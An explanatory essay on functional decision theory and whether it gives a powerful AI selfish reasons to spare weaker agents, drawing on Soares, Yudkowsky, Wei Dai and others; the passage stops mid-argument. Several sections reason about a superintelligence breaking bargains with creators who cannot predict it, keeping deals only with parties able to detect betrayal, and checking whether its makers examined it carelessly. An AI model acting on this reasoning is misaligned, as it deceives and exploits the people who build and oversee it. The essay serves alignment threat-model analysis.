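# Functional decision theory and the protection of weaker agents

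## What does functional decision theory tell an agent to do?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two theories philosophers mostly argue over, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). All three tell an agent to maximise expected utility, which means weighting how much it wants each outcome by how probable that outcome is. They differ in what the agent should imagine changing when it imagines acting differently. Under CDT, the agent picks the act with the best causal consequences. Under EDT, it picks the act that would be the best news about the world. Under FDT, it picks the output of its own decision function that leads to the best outcome, counting every place where that output matters, including other agents' predictions of what it will do.

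One precursor of FDT is Douglas Hofstadter's view that players in symmetric games should reason as if they controlled each other's choices. According to LessWrong's entry on superrationality, he coined the word "superrational" to avoid a quarrel over "rational". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. A later version appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). FDT and updateless decision theory belong to a family usually called logical decision theory (LDT).

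Some writers think that FDT gives an agent a selfish reason to spare weaker beings, even when it has complete power over them and they can never repay it or retaliate. They argue that still stronger agents may exist and may treat this agent by the same rule it follows itself. Soares disagrees. Writing as So8res in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he calls it a common confusion to picture LDT agents as friendly to each other. Who is right depends on what FDT counts as a consequence of a choice.

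### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B.

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Nothing it does now can change what B contains, so taking A as well adds $1,000, whatever probability it gives to B being full. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so agents who follow it mostly find B empty. An EDT agent takes only B, because doing so is strong evidence that B is full. An FDT agent also takes only B, but it does so because it treats the prediction as varying with the output of its decision procedure.

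For the last two agents the accuracy of the predictor matters, and it needs to be surprisingly low. Let *p* be the chance that she predicts correctly, and assume it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Then:

- taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000;
- taking both is worth *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000.

The two expected payoffs are equal when *p* × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000, or *p* = 0.5005. Leaving box A behind therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is more than 0.05 percentage points better than a coin toss. At 99 per cent accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

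Defenders of CDT accept the arithmetic but deny that it bears on what is rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the same attitude to a version in which both boxes are transparent: taking just one is irrational, even though almost everyone who does so gets $1 million. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards an act, predictably leaving the $1,000, regardless of which theory the agent follows or how it reasons, and that any agent is free to do this. A predictor who scanned brains for CDT and fined anyone who followed it would be unfair in a way that this one isn't. Whether readers find this convincing probably depends on whether they think a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do, and there is no neutral way to settle that.

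FDT and EDT recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem but different choices in a blackmail case that Soares devised with Benja Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and then writes to her asking for $1,000. The letter explains his rule, which is to send it only if either the house is clean and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will refuse.

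When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because given the letter, paying means that the house is clean and refusing means that it has termites. An FDT agent considers what her answer changes. Let *t* be the probability of termites. She loses $1,000,000 with probability *t* whether she is someone who pays or someone who refuses. With probability 1 − *t* there are no termites, and she loses $1,000 if she is someone who pays and nothing if she is someone who refuses. Her answer affects when she gets a letter but not whether she has termites, so she refuses. Similarly, learning that kind agents tend to fare well would not give an FDT agent enough reason to be kind to weaker agents unless faring well depended on being kind.

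### The rule and what it depends on

Yudkowsky and Soares write the theory as a single line:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) := \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a\right)\right)$$

Here *P* is the agent's probability distribution over how things are, *x* is what it has observed, *a* is one of the acts open to it (the set 𝒜), and *V* is the utility of the outcome. *G* is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. The underlined expression names the variable in the agent's own model that stands for "what my decision procedure outputs, given these beliefs and this observation". The agent does not have to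 know the value of that variable before it starts.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent sets this variable to "one box" and recalculates. Its body takes one box, and the prediction changes to match with 99 per cent reliability, so B is full with probability 0.99 and the expected value is $990,000. The agent then sets the variable to "both boxes", gets an expected value of $11,000, and outputs "one box" because its value is higher. The formula for CDT looks almost the same, but Soares and Levinstein point out that it intervenes on the action instead of the algorithm. The agent sets the variable for its physical act, which has no arrow leading to the prediction.

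Functional decision theory treats something as downstream of a decision if the two are linked by what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two events are linked in this way when both depend on the output of the same function, whether or not one causes the other. In their example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each compute 6288 + 1048. Neither sends a signal to the other, but someone who sees 7336 on the first can be confident that the second shows it too, and someone who imagines the sum coming out differently should imagine it differently on both screens. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would not change the other. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a clerk who copies down the first calculator's answer would have written something else if the sum had been different.

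A rough test for telling the two kinds of correlation apart is to ask whether the link would survive if the agent ran a different program. *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* gives a similar test. A predictor who reads the agent's source code would predict something different if the agent ran different code. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a predictor who only checks whether the agent once had a professor who took both boxes. That predictor might have an excellent record, but changing the agent's program would not change what the professor did, so an FDT agent facing this predictor takes both boxes.

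### Playing against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma turns all this into a question about how two agents treat each other. Each player, once and without communicating, either cooperates or defects. The payoffs to the first player are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so a CDT agent defects. If the other player is an exact copy in an identical situation, the copy reasons the same way and also defects, and each gets 1 point.

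An FDT agent facing its exact copy considers each possible output of the procedure they share. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and if it is "defect", both defect, for a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates. The other two cells of the table are impossible because the copies cannot give different answers to the same question. An EDT agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that its copy will cooperate.

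The FDT agent gives the copy 2 points only because the same output earns 2 points for itself, not out of goodwill. It would take the 3 if it could. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an election in which ten agents each choose whether to spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth. If all ten vote, each receives $1,000,000; otherwise, none of them receives anything. CDT agents who know that the others are also CDT agents will stay home unless they are already convinced that the rest will vote. FDT agents vote, "not out of altruism", but because each knows that the others are reasoning the same way.

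Exact copies are rare, and the theory is much less comfortable with players who are merely similar. One way to model a similar player is to suppose that with probability *s* it runs the same procedure, so that its choice moves with the agent's own, and that otherwise it makes up its mind independently and cooperates with some probability *c*. Then:

- cooperating is worth 2*s* + 2*c*(1 − *s*);
- defecting is worth 1 + 2*c*(1 − *s*).

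The difference is 2*s* − 1, so with these payoffs the agent should cooperate when *s* is above one half and defect when it is below, whatever the value of *c*. If nine players in ten cooperate for reasons of their own, a cooperating agent will meet cooperation 90 per cent of the time, but with *s* at zero it would earn 1.8 by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting. An unconditional cooperator, a player that cooperates whatever the other does, therefore gives an FDT agent no reason to cooperate in return.

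### Where the theory is unfinished

All of this assumes that somebody can say what *s* is. More generally, the agent needs the graph *G*, and nobody has a method for drawing it.

The difficulty is that a function's output is logically necessary. When an FDT agent that will in fact take one box asks what would happen if its procedure told it to take two, it is asking about an impossible situation, like asking what geometry would be like if Fermat's last theorem were false. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles, or logical counterfactuals when the impossibility is logical, and have not agreed on how to evaluate them. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator that makes a logical sentence true, concede that they do not know how to define it, and then require that the graph of dependencies be supplied in advance. They describe working out these dependencies from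 observation as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory. Soares and Levinstein add that a full theory needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks these gaps are fatal. A real predictor runs some procedure other than an exact simulation of the agent, and the critic sees no fact of the matter about what that procedure would output in an impossible world where the agent's procedure gave a different answer. If the critic is right, FDT recommends nothing, even in Newcomb's problem. FDT could instead use ordinary conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the predictor predicted one box given that the agent's procedure takes one box. But suppose a gene correlates with taking both boxes, and the predictor merely checks for the gene. The revised theory would tell the agent to leave the $1,000 behind because agents who do so probably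 lack the gene. This is the same mistake as paying in response to the termite letter, which FDT was supposed to avoid.

The critic also takes up an example from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A foreign calculator displays a minus sign exactly when a familiar one would not. It may compute the negative of each answer, or it may compute the same answers and its builders write their signs the other way round. MacAskill thinks the physics of the machine doesn't settle which algorithm it runs, and that only an interpretation of its display can.

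Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical. They note that mathematicians reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction, and that people can think about how others would have predicted them had they themselves been different. They also argue that CDT has the same problem, since under CDT the agent must imagine its body doing one thing while its decision function outputs another. Schwarz, in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, rejects the comparison. He says that when a causal theorist imagines taking one box, the decision function in the imagined scenario also outputs one box. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), by a published decision theorist, is more conciliatory toward the critic. It grants that FDT is under-defined but holds that one can build well-defined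 variants that do what FDT was meant to do.

The objection has little force for exact copies, because any adequate account of logical counterfactuals will treat two runs of the same program as changing together. It has more force when the minds differ, and the arguments for protecting the weak concern very different minds: an agent, the weaker ones below it, and a stronger one above it that may have a quite different design. In those arguments, the value of *s* is assumed. It could be high, because two unlike reasoners might converge on the same principle for choosing, as humans and aliens might both arrive at arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this possibility themselves, but neither their formula nor anyone else's gives a value for *s*.

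### Acts, policies and weaker agents

So far the agent has chosen an act. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation of FDT in which it chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. The agent then takes the act the policy assigns to its actual situation.

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem shows why an agent should consider situations other than its present one. An agent is dying in the desert and values death at minus $1,000,000. A driver will take it to the city only if she believes that it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she predicts with 99 per cent accuracy whether it will pay. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying. An agent whose policy is to pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets a free ride one time in a hundred and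 otherwise dies, for an expected loss of $990,000. The FDT agent pays, even though it is already in the city. Such an agent is called updateless because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in.

An FDT agent can evaluate acts or policies, and the choice often makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares set the distinction aside in their paper, and believe it matters only in some dilemmas with several agents. For example, suppose two copies of an agent wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2, each with a red and a blue button, and both win a prize if they press different colours. A copy that considers only what to press in its own room has no reason to favour either colour, but the policy "red in room 1, blue in room 2" wins every time. A rule about the treatment of weaker agents has a somewhat similar structure, because the same rule can cover both the case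 where the agent is stronger and the case where it is weaker, and the agent can evaluate the rule as a whole.

A weaker agent, as the term is used here, is one that cannot by its own acts reward or punish the agent deciding how to treat it, whatever its size or intelligence. A brilliant prisoner with no money, no friends outside and no prospect of release is weaker than a dull jailer. The definition allows that someone else might reward or punish the jailer for how he treats the prisoner. A protective policy is one of sparing or helping weaker agents at some loss to oneself.

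The jailer might adopt a protective policy because he cares about prisoners. Suppose that giving a prisoner an extra blanket lowers the jailer's utility by 1 and that the prisoner's comfort raises it by 5. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend giving the blanket, because the blanket causes the comfort and *V* can include anything an agent wants.

Now suppose he values the prisoner's comfort at zero. Giving the blanket lowers his utility by 1 unit, and he gets nothing back from the prisoner. FDT leaves his utility function unchanged, but it counts more things as affected by his policy, including predictions of him and the choices of others who reason as he does. If any of these effects is worth more than 1 unit to him, he has a selfish reason to give the blanket. If he later discovers that none of them depended on how he treats prisoners, he will stop, whereas a jailer who cares about the prisoner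 would continue.

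## When does the theory favour sparing an agent that cannot reward or punish?

Soares argues that the theory favours sparing such an agent only when something the stronger agent values depends on sparing it, and that usually nothing does. He illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. An entity called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, and tells an FDT agent that it may take either or both. An FDT agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, but it takes both here because Omicron, unlike Newcomb's predictor, fills both boxes whatever the agent is going to do.

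The prisoner's dilemma works the same way. Soares has an FDT agent play against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock will cooperate whatever the agent does, so the agent defects and gets 3 points instead of 2.

The rock is a reasonable model of a weaker agent. Anything the stronger agent can get from a weaker one, such as labour or land, is available however the stronger agent behaves. The 1-point gap between exploiting and sparing plays the same role as the cost of the jailer's blanket. Unlike a rock, a prisoner would hate being exploited, but that makes no difference to a jailer who puts no value on the prisoner's comfort.

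Soares was replying to people who thought that an artificial superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. He agrees that it would cooperate with agents that reason as it does, because it would get more paperclips that way. But he thinks it would also make paperclips out of the people who carelessly built it, since that too would get it more paperclips.

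All this assumes that the agent can tell who the unconditional cooperators are. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, discusses a case from Wei Dai in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas without knowing each other's code. The LDT agents have to cooperate with everyone, because otherwise they would defect against each other. The CDT agent defects against all of them and, with the payoffs used here, gets 3 points per game, while each LDT agent averages 98/99 × 2, or about 1.98.

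An unconditional cooperator hidden in the same crowd would also get cooperation. Suppose a share *u* of the players are unconditional cooperators and the rest are LDT agents who all reason alike. Each LDT agent gets 2 if they all cooperate with everyone, and an average of 3*u* + (1 − *u*), or 1 + 2*u*, if they all defect, so they cooperate as long as *u* is below one half. This protection lasts only as long as the LDT agents can't tell which players are unconditional cooperators, whereas a jailer generally knows which people are his prisoners.

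### A world with third-party enforcers

Soares describes one kind of world in which an FDT agent cooperates even with a player it recognises as an unconditional cooperator. In this world, 10 per cent of players are unconditional cooperators. The other 90 per cent are third-party enforcers, who cooperate with an agent only if it would cooperate with them and would also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Soares gives no payoffs, but those from the earlier table will do. The agent has four policies to choose from:

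| Towards unconditional cooperators | Towards enforcers | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3 |

Cooperating with everyone scores 0.8 points more than the best exploitative policy. The bottom row shows the result for an agent that exploits the rocks but cooperates with everyone else. The enforcers know that it exploits the rocks, so they defect against it even though it cooperates with them.

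Suppose the agent plays only once and is matched with an unconditional cooperator. No enforcer will later reward or punish it, and it would get 3 points by defecting but only 2 by cooperating. A CDT agent would defect. An updateless agent cooperates, for the same reason that it pays Parfit's driver after reaching the city. Soares warns against confusing playing a rock when there is nothing else in the world with playing a rock when the opponent was more likely to have been someone who cares how the agent treats rocks.

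The enforcers also need a way to find out the agent's policy, which the ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't give them. Suppose each enforcer reads the policy correctly with probability *q* and otherwise gets it backwards. An agent that cooperates with everyone can then expect 2*q* points from each enforcer, and one that defects against everyone can expect 3 − 2*q*. With the unconditional cooperators included, the protective policy scores higher when 0.2 + 1.8*q* is greater than 3 − 1.8*q*, which requires *q* to be above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. Newcomb's problem required far less accuracy because the agent there stood to gain a thousand times what it gave up.

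### How many enforcers does it take?

Most worlds would also contain players who cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them and don't care how that agent treats others. Call their share *r*, the enforcers' share *e*, and the unconditional cooperators' share *u*, and assume again that everyone can read the agent's policy. The agent cooperates with the indifferent players in any case, so:

- sparing the unconditional cooperators is worth 2*u* + 2*e* + 2*r*;
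- exploiting them is worth 3*u* + 1*e* + 2*r*.

The indifferent players contribute the same amount to both totals and drop out. Sparing is better when

$$e \times (2 - 1) > u \times (3 - 2)$$

The left side is what the agent loses when enforcers turn against it, and the right side is what it gains by exploiting. Both differences in brackets equal 1, so the enforcers need only outnumber the unconditional cooperators.

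In a population with 10 per cent unconditional cooperators, 5 per cent enforcers and 85 per cent indifferent players, sparing is worth 2 points and exploiting is worth 0.3 + 0.05 + 1.7, or 2.05, so the FDT agent exploits. Although 95 per cent of players cooperate even with an exploiter, this doesn't protect the weak, because those players' cooperation doesn't depend on how the agent treats the weak. The payoffs also matter. If exploiting an unconditional cooperator were worth 12 points instead of 3, enforcers would have to outnumber unconditional cooperators by more than ten to one for sparing to be the better choice.

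Agents can be very good at cooperating with each other without protecting anyone else, as two toy programs show. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website If Anyone Builds It, describes both programs, which come from earlier research at their institute. FairBot cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. PrudentBot also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, except for certain "suckers", against which it defects. As described there, neither program checks how its partner treats suckers. FairBot would spare a rock, since the rock's cooperation is easy to prove, but it wouldn't penalize a partner for exploiting one. These examples don't establish how capable reasoners in general would treat such a partner.

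An enforcer also loses points when it refuses to deal with an exploiter that would have cooperated with it, because both then defect and the enforcer gets 1 point instead of 2. It needs some reason to accept this loss, such as caring about the victims or fearing that it will be the weaker party when something stronger comes along. Soares doubts that many minds would bother. He sees nothing particularly virtuous in cooperating with a rock, and thinks the way to avoid exploitation is to stop being a rock. His view and the opposite one are both guesses about what kinds of minds exist.

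So far every game has had equal stakes. When the stakes differ, counting players gives the wrong answer, so Soares weights them by wealth, measured in whatever the agent wants. In his example, a paperclip-maximiser could fill everything reachable from Earth before it runs into the cosmic horizon or another advanced civilisation, and sparing humanity would mean giving up half of that region. Suppose it expects to meet nine alien civilisations, all enforcers, each of which would offer it trades worth 4 per cent of the region if it had spared its makers. Enforcers make up nine of the ten other parties, as in the world where cooperation won easily. But exploiting humanity gains the machine 50 per cent of the region and loses it trades worth 36 per cent, so it exploits humanity. Soares doubts that all the aliens together would offer enough to change this.

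The same weighting favours the weak when they need very little. If sparing humanity meant giving up a millionth of the region, aliens who cared about humanity would need to offer only slightly more than a millionth in total. Soares grants that a star is easier to get than a galaxy and an asteroid easier than a star, though he adds that even one star system could be made into a lot of paperclips. His argument is convincing against anyone who expects half the universe, but much less decisive against someone who hopes for a small, remote part, because nobody knows whether the aliens' combined offers would come to a millionth or to nothing.

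### When the weaker party chooses first

A weaker agent might not need enforcers if it once had a choice that mattered to the stronger one. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, for example, could refuse a ride to a passenger who wasn't going to pay. A creator is in a similar position when she decides whether to launch an agent that will soon be far stronger than she is. She wants the agent to spend half of everything it acquires on things she values, but she can't make it do so once it is strong enough.

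Let *a* be the probability that the creator launches the agent if it would keep this bargain, and *b* the probability that she launches it if it would not. If the total resources are 1, a policy of keeping the bargain is worth *a*/2 to the agent, and a policy of breaking it is worth *b*. The agent therefore keeps the bargain only if *a* is more than twice *b*. If the creator could predict the agent as well as the driver predicts her passenger, *a* would be 0.99 and *b* would be 0.01, so the agent would keep the bargain and she would get half the resources.

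Soares imagines creators who can't do this. They don't fully understand the agent, and they put the chance that it will hand over half the universe at 50 per cent. That gives them an expected quarter of the universe, whereas a rival team's agent would give them nothing, so they launch it. But they would have reasoned the same way about an agent that was going to betray them, as long as it looked the same from the outside. That makes *a* equal to *b*, and the agent gets twice as much by breaking the bargain as by keeping it, so their estimate should have been close to zero.

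Yudkowsky and Soares later compared this to buying a used car. In the example on If Anyone Builds It, a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman asks $8,000. If the buyer thinks nine cars in ten work, he expects to gain $1,000, so he buys. But if the salesman can see that this buyer can't tell a working car from a broken one, he sells him a broken one, and the buyer loses $8,000. The same salesman may deal honestly with mechanics. Similarly, an AI might keep its deals with parties who can tell which AIs will keep them, and break its deals with everyone else.

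A creator who asks for less doesn't have to be as discerning. If she wants a share *k* instead of half, the agent keeps the bargain when *a*(1 − *k*) is greater than *b*, so a small share requires only a small difference between *a* and *b*. Soares's imaginary opponent suggests asking for a single star system, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe. To justify refusing, the agent would have to be sure that its creators' decision didn't depend on its conduct even to that degree, which seems doubtful.

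Soares thinks the agent can be confident that its creators' decision to launch it did not depend on how it would behave. The agent asks whether they would have decided differently about launching it in particular if it had been going to behave differently. Soares expects humans to be better than chance at approving well-disposed agents over ill-disposed ones, but says that this is the wrong comparison. The agent can also look back at how its creators examined it, and may find that they plainly looked in the wrong place. To be confident at odds of 10²⁴ to one, it needs about as much evidence as 80 fair coin tosses provide, which Soares finds feasible for a superintelligence willing to spend a star's worth of resources on studying humans.

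He offers this as a guess, and it is one of the weaker steps in his argument. The agent could well be that sure about what its creators looked at, but it would also have to be that sure about what makes one decision depend on another, which is the problem FDT leaves unsolved. A superintelligence may have solved it. Any remaining doubt could give the agent some reason to spare a star system, but at such low probabilities it might have equally slight reasons to use the star for many other things.

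Even if a creator can predict whether the agent will keep its word, she also needs to know how large a share it would give her, and to refuse if the share is too small. Otherwise, the agent does best by giving her the smallest share she can tell apart from nothing. She also needs to be able to refuse, which is hard if a competitor is about to launch something similar. And she has to check that she would want what the agent plans to build with her share.

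Soares concludes that anyone who could do all this could probably build an agent that did good things without a bargain. If people can't tell whether a mind will be good to them unconditionally, they can't tell whether it will be good to them as part of a deal, which is a more complicated property. He concedes that building such an agent would take significantly more work than checking one. Some creators might therefore be able to check an agent but not yet build one, and a bargain might help them, though Soares expects such cases to be rare.

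### Can a less capable player count on cooperation?

In a discussion of Soares's essay, Wei Dai remarked that Yudkowsky had taken a position much like the one Soares was attacking, in an argument with Dai about fifteen years earlier over a game of Dai's. In the game, many players meet in random pairs, round after round. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 0; and if only one defects, he gets 3 and the other loses 10. In half of the rounds, everyone learns the result afterwards, and players defect against anyone they know to have defected against a player in good standing. This can keep ordinary players cooperating.

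Dai then added a few "smart" players who predict which rounds will stay private and defect in those rounds. Ordinary players know who the smart ones are, so they expect a smart partner to defect half the time, which would lose them 10 points. The ordinary players may therefore defect against all smart players from the start, which can leave the smart players worse off than the ordinary ones.

Yudkowsky replied that ordinary players can predict what smart players will decide in private rounds, even if they can't predict which rounds are private, so smart players would choose to cooperate in those rounds. Dai answered that, for most of the history of intelligence, less capable creatures could not simulate more capable ones. If an ordinary player can't simulate a smart one, the ordinary player's choice is logically independent of the smart player's decision, and the smart player should defect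 when nobody will find out.

Dai argued in the later discussion that if a less capable player can count on an LDT agent to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, as Yudkowsky's old position held, then humans who had failed to align a superintelligence could "cooperate" by building it anyway, and it would "cooperate" by treating them well. Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called advanced LDT agents friendly. He thought he would have said that they coordinate well with each other, "and not so with us". By a dumb player, he had meant one that couldn't predict which rounds were private but could otherwise simulate the other players faithfully. He apologised for not realising that they were talking about humans. Dai pointed to an old comment in which Yudkowsky had discussed Dai's own reasoning about smart players, which meant that the original conversation had covered at least one human.

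Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that building a superintelligence counts as a move in this kind of game only if the decision to build it depends on how it will behave. People who would build it regardless are unconditional cooperators, and an LDT agent defects against them, so he thought the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong analogy. Dai replied that neither prisoner in the standard dilemma can observe what the other does, so being unable to respond to the other's strategy doesn't disqualify a case. Yudkowsky introduced the idea that players might respond to each other by simulation or logical inference. Habryka answered that players must at least know whom they are playing against.

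The participants disagreed about the label, but none disputed that an LDT agent has no reason to cooperate with a player whose choice doesn't depend on the agent's. The weaker player's ability to predict the agent matters more than its general intelligence. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver can be less intelligent than her passenger, as long as she can tell whether he will pay. Yudkowsky's dumb players can count on cooperation because they can simulate the smart ones, while Dai's lack that ability and so can't count on it. Habryka puts present-day humans facing a superintelligence in Dai's group. He thinks that learning to predict such a mind well enough to bargain with it could be harder than aligning it directly.

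Dai has since said that he doesn't know how to apply these theories in practice. His best guess is that there is very little logical correlation even between two humans, in which case people following LDT would act much the same as if they followed CDT.

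## Can treating the weak well secure good treatment by the strong?

Third-party enforcers protect the weak only if enforcing is in their interest. Some writers think it could be, because every agent, however strong, may have a stronger one above it. Suppose civilisation B has power over civilisation A, C will later have power over B, and D will later have power over C. If C treats B as B treated A, B has a selfish reason to spare A. If D judges C in turn, C may have a selfish reason to enforce the rule. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when one party treats an agent according to how that agent treated another.

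The blogger Scott Alexander put the idea into a short story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother*. An AI called 9-tsiak wakes near the centre of a galaxy, wanting only to maximise a quantity called A. The universe is 12.8 billion years old, so 9-tsiak thinks it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and it expects an older one to crush it. It plans weapons to bargain with that would ruin whole regions of space, and it simulates the older AI to settle terms in advance. The simulated Older Brother is frightened too. It may be the oldest, but it couldn't know that when it woke, so it spent its first milliseconds negotiating a surrender.

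Older Brother proposes a bargain: "if I'm stronger than you, I'll help you and protect your values", provided this isn't too inconvenient, and 9-tsiak promises the same. The stronger AI might leave the weaker one its own star system. Or both might adopt an average of their goals, which Alexander calls a values handshake.

9-tsiak could punish an older AI with its weapons, so it isn't yet a weaker agent in the sense used here. But Older Brother's argument would work without the weapons. The argument is an example of acausal trade, an exchange between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other, where each acts on a prediction of the other's policy. According to LessWrong's entry *Acausal Trade*, such trade works only if the weaker side can do something worthwhile for the stronger. Neither AI in the story knows which of them is weaker, so each can offer what it would do if it turned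 out to be the stronger.

Older Brother's second demand, which protects people, is that 9-tsiak also spare any biological species that might one day build a superintelligence. Older Brother threatens to destroy any AI that hasn't committed itself to this. In the story, this is why humans have never seen aliens, despite the age and size of the universe (the Fermi paradox). A commenter, Loquat, objected that an AI that never came to exist can't retaliate. Any AI making the decision already exists, so it might do better to make peace with existing rivals and conquer everyone who hasn't built one yet. An FDT agent might answer that the output of its decision procedure may already have settled whether its own makers survived, but this works only if older AIs follow the same procedure.

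Two forum posts make the argument without the fiction. One proposes an alliance with a single basic rule, which is to be nice to the weak because you are somebody else's weak. An agent can join without meeting the other members, by working out the rule and following it, and can then expect help from any stronger member that turns up later. The rule has no minimum level of power because, if AIs agreed to cooperate only with minds above the human level, a still stronger group could draw the line above those AIs for the same reason. The other post assigns payoffs in a chain of civilisations, each of which discovers a weaker one and is later discovered by a stronger one.

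### What sparing costs and what it buys

In that model, the stronger civilisation gets 2 if it spares the weaker and 3 if it exploits it. The weaker gets 2 if the stronger spares it and 0 otherwise. A civilisation in the middle of the chain plays both parts, so its total depends on its own conduct and on that of the civilisation above it:

| | Stronger civilisation spares it | Stronger civilisation exploits it |
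|---|---|---|
| **It spares the weaker one** | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| **It exploits the weaker one** | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

Exploiting adds a point in either column, as defecting does in the prisoner's dilemma. But everyone in the middle does better if they all spare weaker agents (4 points) than if they all exploit them (3 points).

Let *m* be the chance that the agent will meet a stronger one that responds to its conduct, sparing it if it spared others and exploiting it if it exploited them. Stronger agents that ignore its conduct contribute the same amount whatever it does, so they drop out. Then:

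- sparing is worth 2 + 2*m*;
- exploiting is worth 3.

Sparing is the better choice when 2*m* is greater than 1, so *m* must exceed one half. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of meeting something stronger, and 60 per cent sure that the stronger agent would care about its record, has an *m* of only 0.48. Sparing is then worth 2.96, which is less than exploiting, so the agent exploits. Even if a stronger agent is certain to come and certain to care, it must read the agent's conduct correctly more than 75 per cent of the time for sparing to be the better choice.

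With other payoffs, let *g* be what an agent gains by exploiting a weaker one and *l* what it loses when a stronger one exploits it. Sparing pays when

$$m \times l > g$$

Defenders of the argument usually assume that *g* is very small. In their scenario, an AI gives up very little by leaving humanity a small territory, and in return gains protection from a stronger AI that could destroy it. If *l* is a thousand times *g*, then *m* need only exceed one in a thousand.

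But this comparison assumes that the agent gives up very little while a stronger agent gives up a great deal for it. Suppose the rule guarantees each civilisation only its home star. An AI that follows the rule leaves one star to the weaker civilisation and may one day keep one star of its own. If it values each star equally, then *g* and *l* are both 1, and sparing the weaker civilisation could be worthwhile only if *m* were greater than 1, which is impossible. If the rule instead guarantees each civilisation everything it holds, an AI with a thousand stars has much more to protect, but a stronger agent must then forgo a thousand stars to spare it, and will want a correspondingly large favour from an agent stronger than itself.

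A commenter on Alexander's story, aphyer, made a similar point about the original bargain. An AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of a universe full of paperclips to the certainty of half a universe. This difficulty doesn't appear with payoffs of 2, 3 and 0 because exploitation in that model is wasteful. The two civilisations get 4 points between them if the stronger spares the weaker and 3 if it doesn't. If the stronger got 4 by exploiting, *g* would be 2, the same as *l*, and even the certainty of being judged from above would leave it indifferent.

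So the argument needs a reason why agents lose more as victims than they gain as exploiters. War might destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over. Or an agent might have diminishing returns, as most people would care more about losing their only house than about gaining a second one. Many agents could have diminishing returns, but the paperclip-maximiser that Soares had in mind probably doesn't, and people most want protection from that kind of agent.

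### Would a stronger agent punish an exploiter?

So far *m* has included the assumption that stronger agents respond to how others behaved. The payoff model's creator tries to derive this assumption. In a chain of civilisations ordered from weakest to strongest, he proposes that the second spare the first. Each later civilisation spares the one below it if that one spared its own weaker neighbour, and otherwise may exploit it. He claims that this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating, whatever has happened so far, even if earlier players broke the rule. He assumes throughout that each civilisation strongly expects to meet a stronger one.

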